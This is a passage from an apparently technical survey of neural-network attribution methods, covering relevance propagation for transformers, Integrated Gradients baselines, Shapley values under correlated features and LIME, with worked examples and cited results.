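Other transformers add positions inside the attention layers. ALiBi, for example, adjusts each comparison between two tokens by an amount proportional to the distance between them. Bakish and colleagues used it to construct a two-token task in which only position matters. They set the query, key and value weights to zero, so the tokens' content has no effect, and set every value to the same constant b. The second token's comparison score is then 1 with the first token and 0 with itself, purely because of distance, and the output is 1 × b + 0 × b = b. The existing rules give both tokens zero relevance because they assign all of it to the zero weights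 or the constant.

Those zeros correctly describe the tokens' content, so they are wrong only if an explanation should also cover position. The construction also omits the softmax, which would make the two weights add up to 1 and the output equal b regardless of distance. The example therefore shows that the rules can't credit position, but a standard attention layer couldn't perform this task.

Bakish and colleagues compute a separate relevance score for position at every layer and combine these position scores with AttnLRP's token scores. In three vision transformers of increasing size, position accounted for 16.75%, 22.39% and 9.22% of all relevance. The final map adds up only the positive contributions, so it no longer sums to the output.

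The measured gains vary by model and task. One test restored tokens in order of relevance and measured how far the model's output remained from its output on the full text. On movie reviews, the new scores reduced this error by 14.5% for LLaMa 2 and by 39% for the much smaller TinyLlama. Scores for position alone reduced TinyLlama's error by 51%. For LLaMa 3 without additional training, the reduction was about 8% on multiple-choice questions and 3% on predicting the next word.

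In every comparison on images, predictions changed less with AttnLRP when the least relevant patches were removed first. When the most relevant patches were removed first, the new method did worse in half of the comparisons, by at most 1.2 points.

### Vision transformers with merged and shifted patches

Newer vision transformers change the design further. Swin limits attention to small windows that shift between layers, PVT shortens the lists of keys and values, and EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a product that takes less computation. Many also merge neighbouring patches as the image passes through the network. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, September 2026) compares the families of attribution methods by what each requires of the network.

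| Family | What the network must have | Where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient methods | Smoothly behaved gradients | Less reliable on transformers |
| Grad-CAM and its variants | A final feature map that preserves locations | EfficientViT |
| Attention rollout | Softmax attention over all patches, with a token that collects the result | Everything except plain vision transformers |
| Perturbation methods, such as LIME | Outputs that the user can query | None of the networks compared |
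| Classic relevance propagation | A known rule for every module | All the transformers compared |

HiLRP has one rule for each type of operation, so it doesn't need a new rule for each network. The four types are linear maps, products of two input-dependent terms, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements. If every rule conserves relevance, any chain of them does too. For attention, HiLRP uses the fixed-weight rule.

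A comparison of HiLRP with 14 existing methods covered ten architectures: two convolutional networks, two plain vision transformers and six hierarchical or hybrid networks. It measured how often each method's highest-scoring pixel fell on the labelled object. Grad-CAM scored 1.00 on Swin but 0.55 on the larger EfficientViT, worse than picking a random point. Attention rollout could run only on the two plain transformers, where it scored 0.64 and 0.48. HiLRP scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on five of the six hierarchical or hybrid networks, but on one plain transformer it scored 0.70, below AttnLRP's 0.78.

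Adding up the relevance reveals a serious failure that the pointing scores don't measure. Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five of the hierarchical networks, using ordinary gradients wherever AttnLRP had no rule. In the table, a sum of 1 means that the pixels' relevance adds up to the network's output.

| Network | AttnLRP pointing score | AttnLRP sum | HiLRP pointing score | HiLRP sum |
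|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The total relevance fell to zero on four networks and tripled on the fifth, but most of the maps still pointed at the object. On the four networks, as in the three-number example, the scores cancel when summed but still have a highest value. The pointing test is also easy to pass because the objects are mostly large and central, so a fixed blob in the middle of the picture does very well without using the image.

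HiLRP's sums are far from 1, and on the smaller EfficientViT the pixels' total falls 87% short of the output. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the loss to the γ-rule in the first layers, where pixels become patches, and claim exact conservation only for the later operations on patches. On the larger EfficientViT, the total also depends strongly on γ, which the theory does not determine. HiLRP thus keeps the total from collapsing completely, but its maps do not account for the whole output.

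Masking-based scores could not distinguish the methods on these networks, so a comparison with estimated Shapley values for segments of each image gives better evidence for HiLRP. On the larger EfficientViT, HiLRP's rank correlation with the Shapley values was 0.42, compared with 0.08 for Grad-CAM. On Swin and PVT, the difference between the two methods was within the noise.

In an ablation, AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29 of the relevance and the fixed-attention rule kept 0.82. On a plain vision transformer, however, the softmax rule located objects better. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) found that sending the full gradient through the attention block, instead of fixing the weights, lowered a localisation score from 0.711 to 0.624 on the same type of network. The full-gradient version did not use AttnLRP's rules, so the two localisation results don't conflict.

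### Running a conservation check

A user can test for these losses without labels or a second model.

1. Choose the number to explain, such as the network's score for one class before the final softmax, and run the method.
2. At each layer, add up the relevance of all tokens and features and divide the total by that number. A ratio of 1 means that nothing has been lost or added.
3. Find the layers where the ratio changes, and work out whether a constant term, a softmax rule, a positional encoding or a missing rule is responsible.
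4. Repeat this for many inputs, leaving out those whose output is close to zero, because dividing by a tiny number makes the ratio meaningless.

To check an implementation, Arras and colleagues suggest setting all the model's constant terms to zero. With the fixed-attention rules, the input scores should then add up to the output almost exactly. For AttnLRP, the sum also has to include the relevance that the softmax absorbs.

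Plotting the totals against the outputs for many inputs can reveal more than an average ratio. When Ali and colleagues did this for a transformer that recognises handwritten digits, the totals from gradient times input tended to fall as the output rose. The totals from their repaired method were close to the output, and the small differences probably came from constant terms.

Some failures come from the code. Nishankar and colleagues found that a popular library of vision models contains variants of layer normalisation that bypass a replacement rule without an error message. Their program therefore stops if a normalisation layer runs without its rule.

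A ratio of 1 does not show that the right features got the credit. You et al. show this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, using the equal split from AttnLRP. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, they are 12, 6 and 6. Both sets add up to 24, but the scores differ even though the function is the same and setting any of the three numbers to zero would make the output zero. They found the same effect in two small attention networks that had the same weights and outputs but performed their operations in a different order. The AttnLRP scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79.

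Rescaling can also make a map pass the conservation test, because multiplying all the scores by one number can make any nonzero total match the output without changing which features rank highest. Arras and colleagues excluded two earlier propagation methods for transformers partly because those methods restored conservation this way. The layer-by-layer totals should therefore be calculated from the relevance before any rescaling.

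## Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Deep Taylor decomposition needs a root point for every neuron. Integrated Gradients needs only one reference input for the whole network, the baseline, and leaves the gradient computation inside the layers unchanged. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed it because the gradient at the input can be zero even when a feature has produced the whole output. Feature i gets the score

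IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

For each feature, Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies this average by the change in the feature's value. As α increases from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, the output changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate over α gives the total change in output, and each feature's score is its integrated term in the sum. The scores therefore add up to f(x) − f(x′), as completeness requires. For f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) with a baseline of 0, the feature's score equals the whole rise in the output, even where the curve has flattened and the gradient at the input is close to zero.

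Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the total of the scores with the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, and adding points if the two don't match. This tests the approximation but not the choice of baseline, because completeness holds for every baseline.

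### What counts as absent

Suppose a network takes one pixel as input, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and detects darkness by computing f(x) = 1 − x. The gradient is −1 everywhere, so the pixel's score is x′ − x, where x′ is the baseline. A black pixel produces the highest possible output, 1, but its score is 0 with a black baseline and 1 with a white baseline.

Both scores satisfy completeness. The black baseline is identical to the input, so there is no difference to explain and the score is 0. This is misleading only if a reader takes it to mean that the pixel didn't matter, which assumes that black means "absent". For this detector, a black pixel is the evidence.

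Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero. This advice works for the detector, because it rules out a black baseline and allows a white one. It doesn't work if we add a second pixel that raises the output as it gets brighter, so that f = (1 − x₁) + x₂. At the input (0, 1), the output is 2.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) |
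| White (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Colours reversed (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) |

The network gives the same output for the black, white and grey baselines, but Integrated Gradients divides the credit differently for each. The only baseline with an output of zero is the input with its colours reversed, which is as patterned as the input.

Sundararajan and colleagues also want the baseline to contain no signal, which a score of zero doesn't guarantee. A tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant". If that image were the baseline, the attributions would include traces of it. For object recognition they choose a black image, while noting that random noise would also qualify. For text they set every number in the word embeddings to zero. No real word has this embedding, but training tends to give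 unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

### What happens between the baseline and the input

The method also assumes that the network behaves sensibly at the points along the line, even if no real input lies there. Suppose two features in a dataset are always both 0 or both 1. Compare these two networks:

- g = (x₁ + x₂)/2
- h = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 4x₁(1 − x₂)

The extra term in h is zero at (0, 0) and at (1, 1), so the networks agree on all real data. But at the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), g returns 0.5 and h returns 1.5. With (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the input, Integrated Gradients gives scores of (0.5, 0.5) for g and (2.5, −1.5) for h, and the entire difference comes from inputs that never occur in the data.

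The scores for h also depend on the path. If we raise x₂ before x₁, the extra term stays at zero and the scores are (0.5, 0.5). If we raise x₁ first, the scores are (4.5, −3.5). The scores sum to 1 on all three paths.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line with a symmetry argument. If two features are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they should get equal scores. They argue that no other single path guarantees this. Averaging over several paths, as the Shapley value does, can also preserve symmetry but may divide the credit differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) and the Shapley value gives (0.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these results seems somewhat subjective.

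Later researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. But such axioms apply once the user has chosen a baseline, so they can't settle whether the black pixel should score 0 or 1.

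### The input-shift test

A good explanation should not depend on whether a file stores black as 0 or as −1. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a test in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*.

1. Add the same vector m to every input.
2. In each first-layer neuron, replace the constant term b with b − w · m. The neuron then computes w · (x + m) + b − w · m, which equals the original w · x + b.
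3. Compute the attributions for both networks and compare them.

The two networks have the same weights, outputs and gradients for corresponding inputs. If the attributions differ, the difference comes from how the data are encoded.

If we subtract 1 from every pixel value in the darkness detector, black becomes −1, white becomes 0, and the function becomes f(x) = −x. With a baseline of zero, the score of a black pixel changes from 0 to 1 because the baseline now represents white instead of black.

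Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They first shifted all pixel values by −1, then added an image to the data, either a checkerboard or a hand-drawn cat.

| Method | Same shift for every pixel | Shift by an image |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, PatternNet | Pass | Pass |
| PatternAttribution | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Pass | Fail |
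| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Fail | Fail |
| Gradient times input | Fail | Fail |
| Relevance propagation with the z-rule | Fail | Fail |

SmoothGrad passes or fails along with the method whose scores it averages. The methods in the first row pass because they use only the weights or patterns, which the shift doesn't change. PatternAttribution passes because adding a constant doesn't change covariances.

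Shifting the input can make attributions very misleading. Kindermans and colleagues calculated a shift that would make gradient times input produce an attribution map that looked like a cat, and kept the shift small enough that the digit in the input stayed visible. Every attribution method they tested except PatternAttribution then showed a cat as the explanation for a digit.

The black baseline fails under the checkerboard shift because it sets every pixel to the lowest value in the dataset. After the shift, this uniform image corresponds to an inverted checkerboard in the original data instead of a black image, and Integrated Gradients correctly shows how the digit differs from that checkerboard. A baseline calculated separately for each pixel, such as its mean or minimum over the dataset, would shift with the data and pass both tests.

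The test can reveal a baseline that depends on the encoding, but it can't identify the right baseline. A baseline defined as the darkest value gives the detector's black pixel a score of 0 in both encodings, and one defined as the brightest value gives it a score of 1 in both, so both baselines pass.

### Scaling and encoding tabular data

In tabular data, zero may be an ordinary, extreme or impossible value, depending on how the user prepared the columns. Koenen and Wright (2024) studied the consequences in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, using simulated data for which they knew each feature's true contribution.

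One of Koenen and Wright's features had a mean of 2 and added its own value to the outcome. Its average score should be about 2 with a baseline of zero, and about 0 with its mean as the baseline. The choice of baseline can therefore move a feature from the top of a ranking to the bottom. Koenen and Wright also repeated Krishna and colleagues' comparison on the data about criminal defendants and found the same conflicting rankings. They attribute the conflicts mainly to the baselines, because each feature's scores from different methods, except plain gradients, were still highly correlated across defendants.

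In a larger simulation, they trained networks on 12 equally strong features and repeated each setting 200 times. They measured how closely each feature's scores followed its true contributions across 1,000 test cases.

- Subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation worked well, because a baseline of zero is then the mean.
- With unscaled features, or features divided by their largest absolute value, methods with a zero baseline became less accurate and less stable as the true effects became less linear. Using the mean as the baseline corrected this.
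- Numbering the categories of a categorical feature (label encoding) caused similar trouble for zero baselines. Giving each category its own column of zeros and ones (one-hot encoding) worked well.

The second result is more informative about the path than about the meaning of zero. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, Integrated Gradients gives feature j the score fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ). Changing the baseline shifts all of that feature's scores by the same amount, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The true formulas had this additive form, so a zero baseline could lower the correlation only where the trained networks departed from that form. This is most likely to happen when zero lies far from the training data. Label encoding causes a related problem. If red, green and blue are encoded as 1, 2 and 3, the straight line from red to blue passes through green.

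Another simulation tested how well methods identify the features that matter at all. Only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and a method succeeded if it ranked those 10 highest. Integrated Gradients with the mean as its baseline did clearly worse than methods that average over many baselines. With the mean baseline, an important feature whose value is average gets a score near zero. The plain gradient identified the 10 features almost perfectly when effects were linear, although it had failed to track the size of the contributions.

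The simulations support standardising the columns. They included no correlated features or interactions, so they don't show that a mean baseline is safe when features depend on one another.

### Averaged baselines, blurred baselines and other paths

Expected Gradients draws many baselines from the dataset and averages the scores, so no colour has to stand for absence. If half the pixels in the data are black and half are white, a black pixel in the darkness detector gets 0.5 and a white one gets −0.5. But the scores depend on the dataset. If 90% of its pixels are black, the black pixel's score falls to 0.1, because the pixel is now close to the dataset average.

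Averaging the scores from many baselines is different from using the average input as the baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that an explicit baseline makes it clear what question the explanation answers, but that a mean state which never occurs can be a poor choice. In its test on the Lorenz system, a simple model of chaotic motion, the mean baseline gave all three variables little importance near the centre. Expected Gradients uses real inputs as baselines, but with photographs, the straight line from baseline to input still passes through unreal blends of the two.

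Using a blurred copy of the input as the baseline defines absence as a lack of detail. This works well for edges and textures, but a large dark area stays dark when blurred, so Integrated Gradients would still give it little attribution even if the model detects darkness.

Other methods change the path. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, compared several of them on ImageNet photographs. They added pixels in order of their scores, removed them in the same order, and subtracted the model's average confidence during removal from its average confidence during insertion. A higher difference is better.

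| Path | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from black | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| From blurred to sharp (Blur IG) | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Features with small gradients first (Guided IG) | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Straight line inside a generative model (EIG) | 0.150 | 0.233 | 0.191 |
| Shortest path along a learned data surface (MIG) | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
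| Large structures first (Spectral IG) | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

EIG and MIG use a generative model to keep the path close to the data, so they address the problem of unrealistic intermediate inputs most directly. Yet they scored about the same as the straight-line path here, and slightly below it on photographs of pets, possibly because they still started from a black image, which is not a realistic photograph. They also add the assumption that the generative model represents the data well.

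The advantage of blurring is less secure than it appears from the table. On photographs of flowers, Blur IG scored almost the same as the straight line for two of the three networks. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, note that a test that removes pixels by blurring them may favour a method that also uses blur. In their own blur-based tests, Blur IG was the best of the existing methods. However, Kim and colleagues also found that it came second in a test designed to prevent the shape of the removed area from revealing the answer.

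The results differ on newer networks. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared the methods on six networks, including three vision transformers. When they revealed pixels in order of attribution score, Blur IG beat plain Integrated Gradients on only three networks, and Guided IG did so on only two. On MobileNetV4, Guided IG scored 0.356 and plain Integrated Gradients 0.169, but on the transformer DeiT3, plain Integrated Gradients scored higher, 0.644 to 0.598. A path that works well on one network may therefore be worse than a straight line on another.

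FRInGe instead defines absence at the output, as a prediction that gives every class the same probability. It gradually changes the image until the network's prediction approaches equal probabilities. This removes the need to choose a colour, but an image can produce such a prediction and still have content, as the microscope example shows. Martino and Tschiatschek therefore penalise rough changes to the image, which brings back a choice about pixels. FRInGe most often ranked first on a measure that compares the size of the scores with changes in confidence. When the test used only the order of the pixels, it scored 0.492 on ResNet18, behind Blur IG at 0.563.

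### What completeness and linearity rule out

Some questions about a model can't be answered from the scores, whatever the baseline. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to any complete and linear method, whether its baseline is a single input or a distribution. They call a method linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. For such a model, a complete and linear method must give feature j a score of fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline.

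Suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds when one feature changes by at most δ. For example, the output might rise or fall. The user has a decision rule that sees only the attribution. Its specificity is the worst-case probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and its sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Tossing a coin, fair or biased, gives two probabilities that add up to 1. The theorem states that for every decision rule

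specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The result has two main conditions. The baseline must put some probability outside the range the user is asking about. The class of models must also be rich enough to include models that behave in any of the ways in question inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks can meet the second condition.

The proof builds models that have the same score but behave differently. Take one feature with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and ask about the range from 0.9 to 1.1. All three of these models start at 0, follow a straight line to 0.9, and reach 5 at the input:

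- The first climbs to 5.2 and then falls with slope −2.
- The second climbs to 4.8 and then rises with slope 2.
- The third climbs to 5 and then stays flat.

Each gives the feature a score of 5. A loan applicant can't tell from the score whether to raise or lower the feature, and a doctor can't tell whether a small change to a watermark on an X-ray would affect the diagnosis. The same construction can produce a score of zero, so a zero doesn't show that the feature has no effect on the model's output near the input.

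These are worst cases, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average. In one setting they describe, for models f(x) = axⁿ − x where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution, the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and asked both kinds of question. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline of zeros was generally worse than one made of each feature's minimum. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

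Several questions can still be answered. The gradient correctly describes the response to a sufficiently small change, and all these methods work if the model is linear. The theorem also doesn't cover a baseline inside the range of interest. Moving the baseline from 0 to 0.9 gives the earlier example, 4t − 3t², a score of −0.17, which has the right sign because the function is falling at t = 1.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many times a user needs to run the model on altered inputs, assuming the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five runs are enough to find out with over 90% probability whether a 5% change in one feature can alter the output by more than 1%. For ten features that may change together, such as the pixels of a watermark, it takes about 20,000 runs. The approach is reliable, but the number of runs grows very quickly with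 the number of features.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that some are nearly linear functions of others. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rank such features differently. Querying one model many times would not remove that disagreement.

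### Attributions built from simpler functions

Because of the problems with the usual axioms, Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity but drop completeness and sensitivity. They start with simple functions for which attributions seem easy to define. With two features between 0 and 1, such a function returns 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. A feature gets credit if its value lies within the rectangle's limits for that feature. It gets more credit if the limits on the other feature are loose, because the output then depends more on its own condition.

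Many small rectangles can approximate any continuous function. Adding up their attributions and making the rectangles ever smaller gives

φ₁(x) = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy and φ₂(x) = ∫₀¹ f(y, x₂) dy.

Each score is the model's average output when one feature keeps its value and the other takes every possible value equally often. This average is called the partial dependence of the output on that feature. Defining the rectangles differently gives other existing methods.

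There is no baseline to choose, and the darkness detector's black pixel now gets a score of 1. But a second pixel that the network ignores would get a score of 0.5, the detector's average output. The scores would then add up to 1.5, although the output is 1. Subtracting the average output from each score would fix both problems in this example, but it would also bring back a comparison with a reference.

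The construction also treats every combination of feature values as equally likely. For the networks g and h, it would average over inputs such as (1, 0), where h returns 4.5 and g returns 0.5, even though no such input occurs in the data. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that every linear attribution that changes continuously with the model is a weighted integral of the model's outputs. The user therefore has to choose weights instead of a baseline, and the weights determine how much the model's behaviour on inputs absent from the data affects the scores.

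## Shapley values and LIME when features are correlated

Integrated Gradients uses a baseline to stand for missing features. Shapley methods average over the values that the missing features might have had, so users have to decide which values to include. This choice makes no difference if the features are independent, but if they are strongly correlated, it can give almost half of the credit for the output to a feature that the model doesn't use.

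The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In the version for models, the players are the features. We start with every feature unknown, reveal them one at a time, and record how the expected output changes at each step. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

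The sum runs over every set S of other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and the value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

φ₁ = ½(v({1}) − v(∅)) + ½(v({1, 2}) − v({2})).

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets a short list of fairness conditions, one of which is that a player who adds nothing to any team gets nothing. But Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that these conditions apply to the value function v, not to the network. A network has no output for an input with some features missing, so someone has to define one. Different definitions give very different scores, all of which are Shapley values.

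### Filling in the unknown features

A marginal value function keeps the known features S at their values and draws the others from the data regardless of those values: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. A conditional value function averages only over inputs that share the known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".

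Suppose the model is f = x₁, which ignores x₂, and both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. We want to explain the output of 1 at the input (1, 1). If we know only that x₂ = 1, the marginal version averages x₁ over the whole dataset, which gives 0. The conditional version averages x₁ over inputs with x₂ = 1, which gives 0.9.

The table also covers the suppressor example with the misleading weights. The input is (y + e, e), where y and e are independent and normal with variance 1, and the model computes x₁ − x₂ = y.

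| Model and input | Value function | v({1}) | v({2}) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ at (1, 1) | Marginal | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| x₁ at (1, 1) | Conditional | 1 | 0.9 | (0.55, 0.45) |
| x₁ − x₂ at (2.5, 2) | Marginal | 2.5 | −2 | (2.5, −2) |
| x₁ − x₂ at (2.5, 2) | Conditional | 1.25 | 0 | (0.875, −0.375) |

The conditional version gives the suppressor a nonzero score, even though it takes the correlation into account. If we learn x₂ first, it adds nothing, because e contains no information about y. But if we already know that x₁ = 2.5, our best guess for the output is 1.25, and learning that e = 2 lowers it by 0.75, to 0.5. Averaging the two orders gives a score of −0.375.

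For any y and e, the conditional scores are (3y + e)/4 and (y − e)/4, so both still contain the noise. With y = 0.5 and e = −2, the output is again 0.5, but the scores are (−0.125, 0.625), so the only informative feature now appears to lower the output.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives a formula that explains this. For a linear model with weights β₁ and β₂ and two standardised features with correlation ρ, the conditional scores are β₁x₁ + T and β₂x₂ − T, where T = (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂). Conditioning moves T from the second feature's score to the first's, and T need not equal the suppressor's marginal score.

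Users can't always tell from a method's name whether it computes marginal or conditional scores. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, note that the inventors of KernelSHAP defined it with the conditional value function but estimated that function as if the features were independent. KernelSHAP therefore returns marginal scores. One variant of TreeSHAP is meant to compute conditional scores, but its estimates can be far off.

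### The case against conditional scores

Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model that predicts diabetes progression from ten measurements of 442 patients. The model used only three of the measurements, but the other seven also had nonzero conditional scores. In a fairness review, a nonzero score for a protected attribute could lead a reviewer to believe that a bank's model uses the attribute even though the bank has left it out.

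Estimating the scores is also difficult. The simplest way is to average the model's output over the training examples that match the known values. With precise measurements, often no other example matches. Any single feature then identifies the example, so the first feature revealed gets all the credit, and averaging over the possible orders gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Accepting near matches avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be.

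The scores also depend on which columns count as features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) derives what happens when a dataset contains an exact copy of a feature. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, a and b, each with a mean of 0. For an input where both equal 1, each gets a score of 0.5. If we also list a copy of b, the score of a rises to 0.67, and b and its copy get 0.17 each. Together they have a third of the credit, down from half, although the model and its output haven't changed. If b were a protected attribute, two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same model by listing different columns.

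### The case against marginal scores

Marginal scores depend on the model's output for inputs that may never occur. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, 95% of real inputs with x₁ = 1 have an x₂ between about 0.05 and 1.75. If we draw x₂ from the whole dataset instead, about 56% of the values fall outside that range. Kumar and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the third feature is the product of the first two, so replacing any one of the three almost always produces an impossible input.

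How much the marginal and conditional scores differ depends on the model. The networks g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and h = g + 4x₁(1 − x₂) from the discussion of Integrated Gradients agree on all real data, where both features are 0 or both are 1. If these two cases are equally common, the conditional scores at (1, 1) are (0.25, 0.25) for both networks. The marginal scores are (0.25, 0.25) for g and (1.25, −0.75) for h. A developer who worries about unusual inputs would want to see this difference, but a user can't learn from it how h treats any real case.

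A dishonest developer can also exploit the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that the resulting explanations made the models look fair.

### Which purposes the two versions suit

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal scores with a causal argument that distinguishes a model's inputs from the real-world quantities they describe. Age and income may have common causes in the world, but either input can be changed without changing the other. Because the model's output depends only on its inputs, drawing the unknown inputs independently of the known ones correctly describes an intervention on the inputs.

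Rozenfeld extends the argument to criticize conditional scores. If x₁ caused x₂ in the first example, it would be reasonable to give x₁ all the credit, (1, 0). If x₂ caused x₁, it would be reasonable to count what x₂ contributes through x₁, which gives (0.1, 0.9). The conditional scores, (0.55, 0.45), are the average of the two. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional scores treat correlation as causation in both directions at once.

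This is a good reason not to read a conditional score as an effect, but we don't have to reject the score altogether. The 0.45 is also the average amount by which learning x₂ changes our expectation of the output, and that meaning involves no causes. Aas and colleagues want explanations of this kind, and they object to marginal scores because those rely on combinations of values that the data would not produce.

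Chen and colleagues accept both versions, which is the better position. They call marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data". Using marginal scores assumes that the model's response to unrealistic combinations of features matters, as it does for a developer preparing for faulty inputs. Using conditional scores assumes that someone can estimate the dependence between features accurately. They add that conditional scores can help detect bias, because a protected attribute that the model never sees can still get a score, as BMI did in their health example.

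A user can sometimes get part of this benefit by changing the model instead of the value function. In their search for the 40 genes behind a simulated drug response, Chen and colleagues also trained a model with a penalty that spreads weight over correlated genes. That model's marginal scores also divided the credit among the correlated genes.

Neither version is enough to answer a question about causes in the world, such as whether the season or the temperature explains a fall in bicycle rentals. The user also has to supply a causal order for the features. In *shapr*, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of Shapley values for a model of daily rentals. Marginal Shapley values attributed the predictions mainly to temperature and very little to the season. Versions that place the season before the weather in the causal order often did the reverse.

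### How LIME builds its explanation

LIME does not average over orders. It explains an output in three steps.

1. It makes many altered copies of the input and runs the model on them. For text and images, it removes random words or patches. For tables, it draws new values for each column separately.
2. It gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the input, usually exp(−D²/σ²). The width σ determines how large the neighbourhood is.
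3. It fits a linear model, called the surrogate, to the weighted outputs. The coefficients are the scores.

Aas and colleagues illustrate how LIME differs from Shapley values with a model that predicts a driver's risk of a crash. Shapley values divide up the difference between the driver's predicted risk and the average for all drivers, while LIME's scores concern the difference from the average for similar drivers.

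LIME ignores correlations in the same way as marginal Shapley values because it alters columns separately. If it switches each feature of g and h between 1 and 0 and weights the four combinations equally, its scores are (0.5, 0.5) for g and (2.5, −1.5) for h.

The width matters even with a single feature. Suppose a model returns 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and we explain its output at x = 1. If the weighted copies are normally distributed around the input with a standard deviation of 0.25, almost none of them reach the step at zero, and the surrogate's slope is about 0.0005. The slope rises to 0.24 with a standard deviation of 1, then falls to 0.10 with a standard deviation of 4. Nothing in the model determines which width, and so which slope, is correct.

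If the model is exactly linear, the width makes no difference, and neither does the correlation. For the model x₁ − x₂, the surrogate is the model itself, so LIME returns (1, −1) and gives the suppressor full weight. This would be true even if every copy were a real example from the dataset. (PatternLocal converts the surrogate's weights into a pattern for this reason.)

### Each method fits a simple model to its own noise

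Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) that LIME is a special case of the framework that Zhang, Han and colleagues later described, in which each method approximates the network with a simpler model. In the 2022 paper, the simpler model is linear, and the methods differ in the random noise they use to alter the input and in what the linear model has to match.

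| Method | How the input changes | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | By vanishingly small random amounts | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | By normally distributed amounts | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | The whole input shrinks by a random factor | Slopes |
| Occlusion | One feature disappears | Outputs |
| LIME | Random features disappear, with most weight on small changes | Outputs |
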